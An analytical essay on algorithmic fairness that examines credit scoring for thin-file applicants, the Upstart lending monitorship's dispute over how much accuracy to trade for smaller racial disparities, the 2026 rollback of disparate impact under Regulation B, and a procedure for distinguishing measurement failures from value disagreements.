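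*Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024) discusses utility bills, which many people with thin credit files pay regularly. Late payment of these bills differs by race, arguably in part because of unreliable energy supplies and poor infrastructure. A missed bill may therefore reflect where someone lives as much as whether they would repay a loan. Payday loan records, which at least two of the three main credit bureaus have begun to include, can make scores more accurate but may also widen the gap in approvals between white and non-white applicants.

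### Accuracy in fair-lending law

Lenders may hesitate to use data that widen the approval gap, because regulators and courts have usually looked for disparate impact in approval rates and prices. Caro and colleagues argue that the law should also consider "differential validity", a difference between groups in how well a lender's decisions match people's ability to repay.

Caro and colleagues imagine a lender that uses an excellent score for one group and flips a coin for the other. If it approves half of each group, the approval rates are equal, but someone in the second group who would repay has only an even chance of getting a loan. They therefore propose comparing approval rates among people who would repay. In the earlier example with thick and thin files, those rates are 54% and 22%.

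The proposal has some basis in existing law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 aims to make credit "equally available to all credit-worthy customers", which is hard to reconcile with a score that is little better than chance for some of them. Caro and colleagues want regulators to state in advance how large an increase in the approval gap they would accept for a given improvement in validity, so that lenders know which models they may use.

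Selective labels make this standard difficult to enforce, since a regulator would have to know whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans. Caro and colleagues suggest looking at how these applicants repaid other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did, or loans from competing lenders. A third option is to run the lender's model on a standard set of applicants. The most reliable option is to give loans to a small random sample of rejected applicants. Regulators could forbid lenders to report or pursue defaults on these loans, so that the experiment does not harm participants.

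The coin-flip example is a convincing objection to judging lenders by approval rates alone. It does not establish how much weight validity should get, which Caro and colleagues leave to regulators. Their proposal also relies on disparate impact, which the federal government has since restricted in lending.

### Who should bear the cost of uncertainty

Until lenders have better data, their mistakes will harm someone. In the earlier example, the lender demanded a higher score from applicants with thin files. It could instead use the same cut-off of 1.0 for everyone. The table compares the results of the two policies, where people are creditworthy if their true quality is above 0.5.

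| | Thick files, cut-off 1.0 | Thin files, cut-off 2.92 | Thin files, cut-off 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 24% | 11% | 34% |
| Creditworthy applicants approved | 54% | 22% | 52% |
| Approved applicants who are not creditworthy | 30% | 41% | 52% |

With the higher cut-off, creditworthy people with thin files are harmed most, because the lender turns away nearly four in five of them. With the same cut-off for everyone, they are almost as likely to be approved as people with thick files, but more than half of the approved applicants with thin files fall short of the lender's standard. The lender loses money on the loans that go bad, or recovers it by charging other customers more. Borrowers who default also suffer from damaged credit and debt collection.

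The underlying problem is mostly a measurement failure, since perfect measurement would end the dispute by letting the lender approve exactly the people who meet its standard. But lenders have to make decisions now, and some defaults result from illnesses or job losses that no data could predict. People who accept every figure in the table can still disagree about whether creditworthy applicants, lenders or other customers should bear the losses from this uncertainty.

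The choice also affects how long the uncertainty lasts. Blattner and Nelson point out that people who cannot get credit do not build up the records that would make their future scores more accurate. A lender that lends to them bears the losses from those who default, while its competitors can see the improved files of those who repay and offer them cheaper loans. No single lender has much reason to pay for information that helps its rivals. This is an argument for sharing the cost, perhaps through a public loan guarantee, but taxpayers might reasonably object to paying.

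## Upstart's lending model: a dispute over how much accuracy to give up

Lenders can sometimes narrow the gap between groups by adjusting a model, but this usually makes its predictions a little less accurate. From 2020 to 2024, the American lending company Upstart and two advocacy groups tried to agree on how much accuracy a lender should give up for a smaller gap. They failed to agree on this, though they settled most of their other questions. A monitor could test Upstart's own models and data during the discussions, which few lenders would allow.

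### Why Upstart accepted a monitor

Upstart's software helps banks and investors decide who gets a consumer loan and at what interest rate. It uses machine learning and information that traditional credit scores leave out, including applicants' education. The company said it wanted to reach people with short credit histories, whose scores are often noisy. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges paid more for loans than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed the finding.

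In December 2020 Upstart, the Center and the civil rights law organisation NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, assisted by specialists in statistics and machine learning. Upstart paid for the work, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024). The payment gave the monitor a reason to be lenient with the company, but the monitor's conclusions do not suggest that it was.

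Before the tests began, Upstart changed how it used education data, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). It stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges it classed as minority-serving had the same average as the rest.

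### What the monitor found

The monitor examined the model's input variables, its decisions on applicants in 2021, and the repayment records of past borrowers. It had no repayment records for people Upstart had rejected, so it faced the same selective labels problem as other credit research.

No single input appeared to act as a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but the monitor could not rule out that the model combined several inputs to form one. Differences in interest rates between groups were below the monitor's threshold for concern. However, the approval impact ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants was below 0.90, the level at which the monitor would look for a less discriminatory alternative and a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule.

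To find alternatives, the monitor retrained the core of Upstart's model many times, leaving out different inputs and changing the training settings. It measured accuracy with Upstart's own error score, which covers both default and early repayment and is lower for more accurate models. Two of the results appear below, with figures from Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022).

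| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, reaching at least 0.90 |
| Number of loans taken out | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced its existing model before the tests were complete. The monitor therefore asked the company to apply the same methods to future models. Upstart agreed to test for disparities before every update and to search for alternatives whenever a group's impact ratio fell below 0.90. It rejected only the monitor's standard for deciding whether an alternative was accurate enough. Long discussions did not resolve the disagreement, and the monitorship ended on 27 March 2024.

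### Two correct answers about accuracy

Upstart and the monitor both tested models by cross-validation. The lender divides its loan records into equal parts, trains a model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once.

In the invented example below, accuracy is the share of loans whose outcome a model predicts correctly. The standard error measures how much an average would typically vary if the lender repeated the test on new data of the same kind.

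| Part of the data | Existing model | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.807 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.770 | 0.763 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.830 | 0.825 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.790 | 0.791 | −0.001 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.789 | 0.011 |
| Average | 0.800 | 0.795 | 0.005 |
| Standard error | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

The monitor checks whether the alternative's average falls within the existing model's range of uncertainty. The existing model scores 0.800 ± 0.010, so its average on new data has about a 68% chance of landing between 0.790 and 0.810. The alternative's 0.795 is inside this range, so the monitor would accept it.

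Upstart's method measures the difference in accuracy between the two models on each part of the data. The average difference is 0.005 ± 0.002, and the existing model is more accurate on four of the five parts. If the models were equally accurate, a lead this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Upstart would conclude that the alternative is worse and reject it.

The two methods give different answers because some parts of the data are harder to predict than others. Both models do badly on part 2 and well on part 3. This shared variation widens the monitor's range, but it cancels out when Upstart subtracts one model's score from the other's, so a small but consistent gap between the models can still show up.

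Both calculations are right. The alternative model is less accurate, and the loss is smaller than the normal variation in the existing model's results. A 0.005 difference in accuracy means 50 more wrong predictions for every 10,000 loans. People who accept both calculations can still disagree about whether approving, say, 100 more Black applicants would justify those errors.

Neither method is a good way to decide how much accuracy to give up, because both depend on how much data the lender has. With sixteen times as many loans in each part, the standard errors would be about a quarter as large. The monitor's range would then be 0.7975 to 0.8025, and the same alternative would fail, although it would still make 50 more mistakes per 10,000 loans. A lender with very little data might have to accept a large loss of accuracy. Upstart's method has the opposite weakness, because with enough data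 even one extra mistake in 10,000 would count as a real difference.

The monitor ran into this problem in its work. Using five test results, it calculated a range of 10 error points either side of the existing model's average. With the 15 or more results that Upstart normally used, the range would have been about 5 points either side, and Model 2, at 4.8, would only just have passed. The monitor thought 5 points was probably too narrow because the extra results were not independent. It did not propose a fixed number for future models.

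### How much loss, and who must prove it

The monitor argued that Upstart had already accepted some uncertainty by using its existing model. If the company accepted any performance within a certain range from that model, it could hardly say that another model likely to perform in the same range would fail to meet its needs. Some other lenders are more lenient and will consider an alternative up to 5% worse on their chosen measure of accuracy.

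Relman Colfax, the monitor, also warned that a lender that requires an alternative to perform as well as its existing model would "rarely if ever" adopt one, and that its search could become "window-dressing". Developers tune the existing model to do as well as possible on one measure, so a model that also has to reduce disparities will usually do slightly worse on it. Upstart answered that its approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

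Upstart mainly argued that accuracy is what it sells. Banks and investors supply the money for its loans, and they may take it elsewhere if borrowers default or repay early more often than Upstart predicted. Nat Hoopes, its head of public policy, told American Banker that bank regulators had not signaled that they would accept less accurate predictions of default. Upstart generally wanted a new model to improve the error score by at least 1 point before it would pay for an update, so its objection to losing 4.8 points was not just an excuse.

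Some of this disagreement was about facts. The monitor trained a simpler model and an alternative with smaller disparities on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error score was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better than the first model on two of five parts of the data. If losses usually shrink this much in practice, Upstart would have given up little accuracy by adopting Model 2. But this was one trial on a simplified model, and the monitor had also used the later loans to help choose which inputs to remove, which may have made the alternative look better than it was.

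The estimated 3.6% fall in profit is uncertain too. The monitor calculated it by assuming that the existing model's predictions were exactly right, though it knew they were not. For instance, the model had predicted too many defaults on loans from 2017 and early 2018. The estimate also left out any profit from good borrowers whom Upstart had rejected. The true loss could therefore be smaller than 3.6%.

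"Accuracy" also covered predictions of both default and early repayment. Model 2 was about as good as the existing model at identifying borrowers who would default, so most of its extra error may have come from predicting early repayment. Early repayment costs investors interest but does not mean the borrower couldn't afford the loan. Someone concerned only with responsible lending might therefore see almost no loss of accuracy in Model 2, while an investor would see one. The evidence for this is limited, because the monitor compared the models' default predictions using a different measure from Upstart's error score, and that measure may miss small differences.

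Better evidence on these points would have narrowed the dispute. Suppose everyone knew that Model 2 would cost investors exactly 3.6% of their profit. Upstart would earn more in fees, because more people would take out loans, but it might lose investors. The parties would still have to decide whether investors should give up that profit so that more Black applicants could borrow, and that part of the dispute is a value disagreement.

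Upstart and the monitor used similar language, which made their disagreement harder to see. Hoopes said that both had the same goal and that a company should adopt a less discriminatory model if it can. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), he added that Upstart's measures achieved "the same fairness objectives" as the monitor's. But their agreement was partly verbal, because they disagreed about how good an alternative must be before a company "can" adopt it.

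The law did not settle the matter either. Under the federal rules then in force, a practice with unequal effects could be illegal if a less discriminatory one would "reasonably" meet the lender's needs as well. Some courts had required the alternative to be "equally effective," and one of them had said this meant comparable, not identical. Relman Colfax knew of no case applying these phrases to models like Upstart's. It thought a court might well accept its standard but conceded that one could instead require equal accuracy.

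When the evidence is uncertain, the result can depend on who has to prove what. In a disparate-impact case, the challengers have to show that a suitable alternative model exists. If they must prove that the alternative is just as accurate, the challengers in the invented example lose, because the difference of 0.005 is well established. If the lender instead had to prove that the loss of accuracy would harm its business, it would need evidence about defaults and profits, and a figure as doubtful as Upstart's 3.6% might not be enough.

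Kareem Saleh, whose company FairPlay AI tests lending models for fairness, told American Banker that "reasonable people could disagree" about where to set the threshold and that regulators were unlikely to provide an answer. The monitor, Upstart and the advocacy groups nevertheless all asked regulators for guidance on when lenders should adopt an alternative.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

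Two years later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the question from Regulation B, its rules for putting the Equal Credit Opportunity Act into effect. Since 1977 the regulation had said that lenders could be liable for unequal effects they did not intend, known as disparate impact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published in April and in force since 21 July, declared that the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. The change follows President Trump's 2025 order against the doctrine.

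The bureau argues mainly from the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The bureau does not read that phrase as referring to effects. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws, but those laws contain phrases about the results of an action, such as "otherwise adversely affect" and "otherwise make unavailable". The bureau also objects that the 1977 regulation relied entirely on congressional committee reports and not on the text that Congress passed.

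The bureau added that the doctrine may work against the Act's purpose, because lenders worried about liability might consider race when designing their policies, or avoid new methods whose effects they cannot predict. Opponents replied that the bureau had given no examples of lenders using race in this way. Better evidence could settle that point, but lending data cannot resolve the bureau's main argument, which is about what the Act means.

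Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) sets out the critics' legal case. The Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in Griggs, the case that established disparate impact. When Congress expanded the credit law in 1976, a Senate report named Griggs as a guide to applying it. Regulators kept that interpretation for almost 50 years, under presidents of both parties.

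Other critics pointed to a section of the Fair Housing Act on property loans, which the Supreme Court said in 2015 allows disparate-impact claims even though it contains no phrase about effects. This is a strong objection to the bureau's reading. The bureau replied that the Court had barely explained this conclusion, and that the credit law, unlike the housing law, has no neighbouring section that mentions effects.

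The rule changed which effects count under the bureau's reading of the Act, but not the effects themselves. If a lender approved 40% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants on 20 July, its impact ratio was 0.8, and the same model applied to the same people on 21 July would give the same ratio. An alternative model that was 0.005 less accurate before the rule would still be that much less accurate after it. Before the rule, the lender and its critics could argue about whether the law required the lender to accept that loss of accuracy. On the bureau's reading, the lender does not have to adopt an alternative even if it is exactly as accurate as the existing model.

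Lenders are still liable if they intentionally use a neutral-looking factor as a stand-in for race. That liability would not help someone challenging a model like the one the monitor tested, where the approval gap was clear but there was no evidence of such a stand-in.

The rule also restricts another approach the parties had discussed. Upstart had proposed lower interest rates for traditionally disadvantaged applicants, identified partly by neighbourhood, through a "special purpose credit program", which the Act permits for groups who would otherwise struggle to get credit. The monitor and the advocacy groups declined to endorse the plan. Under the new rule, for-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programmes.

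Lenders still have some legal reasons to look for alternatives. NCLC notes that borrowers can bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act. They may be able to rely on state law for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that the state's law covers unequal effects.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule, and both involve participants in the Upstart dispute. The National Fair Housing Alliance brought the first in Washington, D.C., and Relman Colfax is one of the firms representing the plaintiffs, who argue that the rule conflicts with the Act and that the bureau did not properly analyse its costs or answer the comments. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed the second on 29 October 2026, with the Legal Defense Fund among their lawyers (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration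 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). If either suit restores the old wording, lenders will again have to consider alternatives that "reasonably" meet their needs, with no official guidance on how much accuracy that requires them to give up.

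## What the cases share, and a procedure for diagnosis

In six of the seven cases, investigators learned about the cause of a harm by repeating a measurement, or by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. For instance, Obermeyer and colleagues changed the label, and Blattner and Nelson changed the model. The exception is New York's hiring audits, which only record how many people an employer selects from each group and reveal the least about the cause.

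| Case | Stated goal | Proxy | Test used | Result | Share of each cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | Help the patients with the greatest need | Medical spending | Swap the label | Black patients' share of the top group rose from 14.1% to 26.7% | Measurement: at least 55% of the rise. Choice of goal: at most 45% |
| Toxic comments | Hide comments that people find toxic | Majority vote of a few raters | Repeat the ratings | Removing inconsistency closed an eighth of the gap to a perfect score | Inconsistency: about 12%. Misreading and values: the rest, in unknown proportions |
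| False posts | Limit harmful falsehoods | Fact-checkers' verdicts | Hold the facts fixed | Democrats favoured removal by 35 points more than Republicans | Remaining disbelief: roughly a quarter. Values: probably most of the rest |
| Hiring scores | Find people whose traits suit the job | Score from a résumé or profile | Change something irrelevant | Rankings changed with the file format and the source | Unstable scores: all measurement. Use of personality at all: values |
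| Hiring audits | Treat groups fairly | Impact ratio | Perfect-measurement question | The same ratio fits a perfect tool and a biased one | Unknown without records of job performance |
| Credit scores | Lend to people who will repay | Score from past borrowing | Refit the model | Better models barely narrowed the accuracy gap | Noise: about 47% of the approval gap for minority applicants, 4% for low-income ones |
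| Upstart | Lend accurately and fairly | Upstart's error score | Retrain with other inputs and settings | A smaller gap cost 4.8 points of error | Mostly values, with some unsettled facts |

The percentages are rough and describe different quantities, such as places on a patient list or loan approvals, so they do not show which case was worse. The part that measurement failure does not explain is not necessarily due to value disagreement. In the credit case, the rest of the approval gap may partly reflect real differences in default risk.

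### Why the size of a harm does not show its cause

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that nobody can infer misalignment from outcomes alone, although people who see a large harm often assume that someone wanted the wrong thing. A system can cause harm by accident or through outside events while doing what its developers intended, and it can depart from their intentions without causing any harm. People can also easily reconstruct intentions afterwards and call nearly any bad result "unintended", so that "misalignment" explains every failure and no evidence can count against it.

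Großmann imagines an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Judged by what people knew then, the system did what they wanted. If transformers later caused great harm, anyone who judged the system only by its consequences would have to say it had been misaligned all along. Großmann therefore recommends judging a system against a target fixed in advance, much as negligence law considers what someone could have known when they acted.

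The size of a harm likewise doesn't show whether it came from measurement failure or value disagreement. In the invented hiring example, the impact ratio was 0.5 whether the tool was perfect or had learned from biased ratings. With ten times as many applicants, ten times as many people would lose out in either version, but the cause would not change. The real cases also show no link between size and cause. The hospital cost algorithm caused widespread harm, mainly through measurement failure, whereas Upstart and its monitor could not settle a value disagreement over a few points of error. Size is still a good guide to how urgently someone should investigate a harm.

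More data of the same kind may not help. Kusner and Loftus (2020, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*) explain that many different causal stories can produce the same data. They imagine visa records that list each applicant's country, religion, type of work and result. The records could look identical whether or not religion influenced the decisions. To find out, researchers need experiments, expert knowledge or further assumptions.

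A company's statements to buyers before anyone finds a problem, such as Optum's marketing, are better evidence of its goal than what it says afterwards.

However, people may dispute a written target. Großmann separates deciding what the target should be from finding out what people want and what an action will do. Value disagreements fall under the first problem and most measurement failures under the second. Targets also change over time, sometimes because of the system. People who spend years on a strictly moderated site may become less tolerant of rudeness, so a diagnosis of the site's disputes can go out of date.

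### The procedure

The tests from the seven cases fit together in the following order.

| Step | What investigators do | What a clear result shows | Typical false result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the goal | Describe the dispute without the contested word | Whether the parties mean the same outcome | A moral dispute looks verbal because no words remain to state it |
| 2. Ask the perfect-measurement question | Ask whether each party would still object if everyone knew every relevant quantity | Which parts of the dispute probably concern values | A dispute about who should bear unavoidable errors looks like a measurement failure |
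| 3. Repeat the measurement | Measure the same thing again, or change something irrelevant | How much of the result is inconsistency | A lasting misreading looks like a sincere opinion |
| 4. Refit the model | Keep the data and label, and change the model | Whether the model caused the errors | An unpredictable outcome looks like bad data |
| 5. Swap the label | Keep the stated goal, and train on other proxies | How much of the harm the old proxy caused | The harm persists because all the proxies share a fault |
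| 6. Hold the facts fixed | Give everyone the same facts | How much disagreement remains | People doubt the facts, so a factual dispute looks like one about values |
| 7. Offer a better measure | Offer the owner a measure that serves its stated goal better | Whether the owner wants the stated goal | An owner that refuses because of cost appears to have a different goal |

Restating the goal and asking the perfect-measurement question come first because they require only conversation, and the answers help investigators decide which data to collect. Repetition comes next because inconsistency makes any later comparison between models or people less clear. Refitting comes before the label swap because a weak model can make a good label look bad. The fixed-facts test requires reliable facts to give people, which the earlier steps may supply. The offer comes last because investigators must first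 have something better to offer.

Few investigators can take every step, because outsiders seldom have a company's training data or know its model's objective. An outsider can still resubmit the same résumé or survey users about a post. If the company refuses access to the data needed for refitting and label swaps, investigators should report that part of the cause as unknown.

### Removing the contested word

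Two people can argue about whether something is "toxic" or "fair" when they disagree only about what the word means. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement of this kind. In a well-known example from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the tree is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. People who disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel can settle the dispute by separating the two meanings.

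Chalmers proposes a "method of elimination" for detecting verbal disputes. The parties stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence they still disagree about whose resolution would settle at least part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute is at least partly about something other than words. If they find none, it is probably verbal. When each side has its own definition, they can give the two meanings separate names, such as toxic₁ and toxic₂.

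Suppose Ann says that a comment calling a tax plan "idiotic" is toxic, and Ben says it is not. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity has two parts, so let toxic₁ mean "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable" and toxic₂ mean "likely to make people leave the discussion". There are several possibilities:

- Ann and Ben agree that the comment is rude and that nobody will leave because of it. Their dispute about the comment was verbal.
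- They disagree about whether people will leave. This is a question of fact, and the website could look for an answer in its records.
- They agree on both points, but Ann wants the site to hide rude comments anyway. They have a value disagreement that the word "toxic" had obscured.

"Fair" works similarly in the argument over COMPAS, the crime-risk score. A score is fair₁ if a high-risk rating is equally likely to be correct in each group, and fair₂ if people who will not reoffend are equally likely to be flagged as high-risk in each group. Both sides could agree that the score is fair₁ but not fair₂, and still disagree about which standard courts should use.

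If they also had to give up the word "should", they could no longer state their disagreement, but that would not make it verbal. Chalmers calls this problem "vocabulary exhaustion". Two people may agree on every non-moral fact about an action and still disagree about whether it is right, but they cannot state that disagreement without "right", "ought" or similar words. Investigators should therefore stop removing words when only such words remain, and record a probable value disagreement.

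A verbal dispute can also have serious consequences, for example when a law or contract depends on the disputed word. A court's reading of "reasonably" could have decided which model Upstart had to use.

A company might also dismiss a complaint by calling it merely verbal. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal philosophical dispute is to declare it over. According to *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal carries a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers tend to choose their words carefully. People who complain about software may be less careful, so real confusion over words is probably more common among them. Even so, a company that would benefit from ending the argument should not make this diagnosis alone.

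### Catching false results

The perfect-measurement question can make a value disagreement about uncertainty look like a measurement failure. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) divides an algorithmic decision into ethical norms and beliefs about the facts. The norms include how much risk of error a decision-maker will accept. Perfect measurement would remove that risk and end any dispute about it, but lenders will always face some risk, as the credit case showed. It helps to ask the question twice, first supposing perfect knowledge and then the best measure anyone could realistically build. If only perfect knowledge would end a dispute, someone has to make a decision about values now.

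Repeated ratings cannot reveal a mistake if a rater misreads a comment the same way each time, so investigators also need to give raters the missing fact, as in the dialect experiment. Repetition can also make a problem look worse than it is. Gordon and colleagues point out that a rater who gives two different answers may find either acceptable, so a classifier that picks the less usual one does little harm. They also suggest that a pilot of about 1,000 comments, far too few to train a good classifier, can show the best score any classifier could reach, so a company can find out how much people disagree before it builds one.

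Refitting a model and changing its label both rely on records of what happened under earlier decisions. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) draws on earlier statistical work showing that risk under those decisions can differ from risk under new ones. A person who defaulted on a loan at 25% interest might have repaid it at 10%. A model refitted to the same records, or trained on a different label from them, could miss this.

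When a harm persists under every label, investigators also need to know whether the labels share a fault. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, offers a partial check. Investigators choose an outcome that the score should not be predicting, such as race, and compare the average prediction error for it with the error for each acceptable proxy. The score passes if

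E[error for the forbidden outcome] > E[error for the acceptable proxy]

holds for every acceptable proxy, by more than chance would explain. Coston first recalibrates the predictions for each outcome so that the result does not depend on how common the outcomes are.

Suppose a university's admissions score has an average error of 0.18 for graduation, 0.20 for later employment, 0.24 for gender and 0.19 for race. With enough data, it passes for gender but not for race, because it predicts race better than it predicts employment. In a real admissions example, Coston established validity with respect to gender but not race. Failing the test is inconclusive, because the test is designed to avoid approving bad scores and may reject a good one. Passing also depends on which proxies are listed as acceptable. If investigators had listed spending as acceptable in the hospital case, a score that predicted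 spending much better than race could have passed and still underestimated Black patients' needs.

Researchers running the fixed-facts test should ask people afterwards what they believe, as Appel and colleagues did. The people in their survey who accepted that a headline was false did not differ significantly from the whole sample in gender, age, income or education, but they could have differed in ways the survey did not record, such as trust in fact-checkers.

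Investigators can interpret a refusal in the offer test by offering to pay for the switch. An owner that still declines probably wants something other than its stated goal, unless the new measure has drawbacks that the investigators overlooked. None of the seven cases includes a clear refusal of this kind. Upstart resisted alternatives like Model 2, but that model was less accurate by the company's own measure, so resisting it was consistent with the company's stated goal.

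### Estimating shares when the causes are mixed

Most of the seven cases had more than one cause, so attributing each of them to a single cause would have been partly wrong. Estimating each cause's share also shows how much a better measure is likely to help. In the credit case, a lender that blamed "noisy data" for both approval gaps would give low-income applicants false hope about what better data could do.

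The shares of harm due to measurement failure alone and to value disagreement alone may not add up to the total, because some harms involve both. Suppose a site's classifier removes 100 posts a week that speakers of a dialect want to keep. It removes 60 only because its raters misread the dialect, and 25 only because the site forbids mild insults that the speakers consider acceptable. The other 15 contain both a misread phrase and a mild insult, so the site would restore them only if it both corrected the labels and changed the rule.

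| Action | Posts restored |
|---|---|
| Correct the labels only | 60 |
| Change the rule only | 25 |
| Do both | 100 |

If the site corrects the labels first, measurement failure accounts for 60% of the harm. If it changes the rule first, correcting the labels restores the remaining 75 posts, so measurement failure accounts for 75%. Neither figure is more correct, so investigators should report a range of 60% to 75%. The difference of 15 percentage points is the share of posts that have both causes.

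Such figures are better given as ranges, because a single number can look more precise than it is, especially when it comes from a simulation. People who decide what to do about a harm will assume something about its causes even without an estimate, and others can check a stated range more easily than an unstated guess. Where there is no evidence, as with most hiring audits, "unknown" is a better entry than an invented percentage.

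### Whether to repair measurement first

Correcting the measurement failure first can help people on both sides, and it leaves a smaller dispute with clearer figures, as the revised estimates for hiring tests did. Checking validity first also lets people make progress before they agree on a definition of fairness. Coston notes that the test described above does not require anyone to decide which error rates should be equal across groups.

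But a repair can raise questions about the goal. In Coston's view, developers who cannot establish validity should revisit how they formulated the problem, and even consider whether the task is suitable for prediction. Participants quoted in the *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (2026) also warned that decisions about measurement often contain policy judgements, which look objective once they are part of an algorithm. If engineers alone choose the new measure, they may settle the value disagreement without telling anyone.

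Better measurement can make things worse if the purpose is wrong. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an oppressive state that uses an algorithm to sort people into a category so that it can mistreat them. The state has no right to use the algorithm, even if it is valid, and correcting any errors would only help the state find more people to mistreat.

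Repairs also take time, and an owner that benefits from the present system may be happy to keep studying it. Fixing the measurement should therefore come first when the parties accept the system's purpose, agree on a written definition of the goal, and can expect a repair soon. The hospital case met these conditions reasonably well, but the dispute over false posts did not, because a better detector would have left most of the partisan gap in place. When people object to the purpose itself, they should be able to argue about it before anyone spends years making the system more accurate.

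## Whether choosing a measure is already a choice of values

The procedure for diagnosis assumes that investigators can find fault with a measure without taking sides on what people ought to want. Many philosophers of science and experts on testing would doubt this, because they think that values enter a measure as soon as someone designs it. Together, their arguments support an objection to the whole distinction between measurement failure and value disagreement:

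1. Every measure needs a definition of its construct and a limit on how much error is acceptable.
2. People cannot choose a definition without relying on values.
3. People cannot choose how much error to accept without relying on values.
4. Every measurement failure is therefore partly a value disagreement.

The argument that choosing a measure is already a choice of values rests on premises that are largely true of constructs like toxicity and fairness, but its conclusion does not follow from them. That conclusion would mean that nobody can repair a measure first and argue about goals later, and that a company promising "better data" is always taking a side.

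### Values in the definition

Philosophers call a concept "thick" when it both describes and evaluates. *Democratising Measurement* (Alexandrova and Fabian, 2022) examines how scientists measure one such concept, wellbeing. A researcher may define it as satisfaction with life, as a certain kind of feeling, or as a set of conditions such as health and income. Each definition reflects a view of what makes a life good, and no observation can show which view is right. Some researchers defend life satisfaction as the democratic choice because it lets people judge their own lives. Alexandrova and Fabian reply that nobody asked those people whether life satisfaction is what they mean by wellbeing. "Toxic" is also a thick concept, since calling a comment toxic both describes and condemns it.

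Designers often choose a definition without noticing. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, points out that developers build systems even when nobody has agreed on what a term means. If they use past salary as a proxy for "employee quality", the system will rate women as worse employees wherever employers have paid them less. Jacobs calls such choices a hidden form of governance. A sign-up form that requires users to choose one of two genders determines who can have an account, although its designers may have thought they were only naming a variable.

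A definition can also favour one side even when the concept expresses no judgement. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, gives the example of a country's carbon emissions. Statisticians can assign the emissions from making a television to either the country that produced it or the one that bought it. Both definitions are purely descriptive, but they put the blame on different governments.

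Arguing about the definition may not help, because some disputes of this kind may never end. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) imagined a bowling championship with no points or judges, where the title belongs to whichever team plays best. One team specialises in speed, another in direction and a third in spin. Each team's supporters sincerely believe theirs is the true champion and have good arguments for it, but no general rule could decide between them.

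Giving each meaning its own name, as Chalmers recommends for verbal disputes, would not end this argument. The supporters could agree that one team is champion₁ for speed and another is champion₂ for direction, and still disagree about how the game should be played. Gallie saw that a critic might call this mere confusion between different games. He answered that all the teams learned their style from the same exemplar, an earlier team or tradition that everyone accepts as a model, but gave different weight to different parts of its play. He also required that competition between the rival uses of the term plausibly help develop what everyone admired in the exemplar.

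Jacobs describes fairness as essentially contested, and the legal disputes over hiring fit Gallie's account reasonably well. Supporters and opponents of disparate impact both appeal to the Civil Rights Act and accuse each other of misreading it. "Toxic" fits less well because there is no past discussion that everyone treats as a model of a healthy one, so more of the disagreement about toxicity may be confusion over words.

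The premise about definitions is too strong if it covers every choice a designer makes. Ohnesorge counts a choice as value-laden only if it has morally significant consequences and is not forced by the evidence. Choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit has no such consequences. Choosing to measure global temperature with instruments instead of people's impressions does, but the evidence forces that choice.

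### Values in the acceptable error

Rudner (1953) made the older argument, about error, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk".

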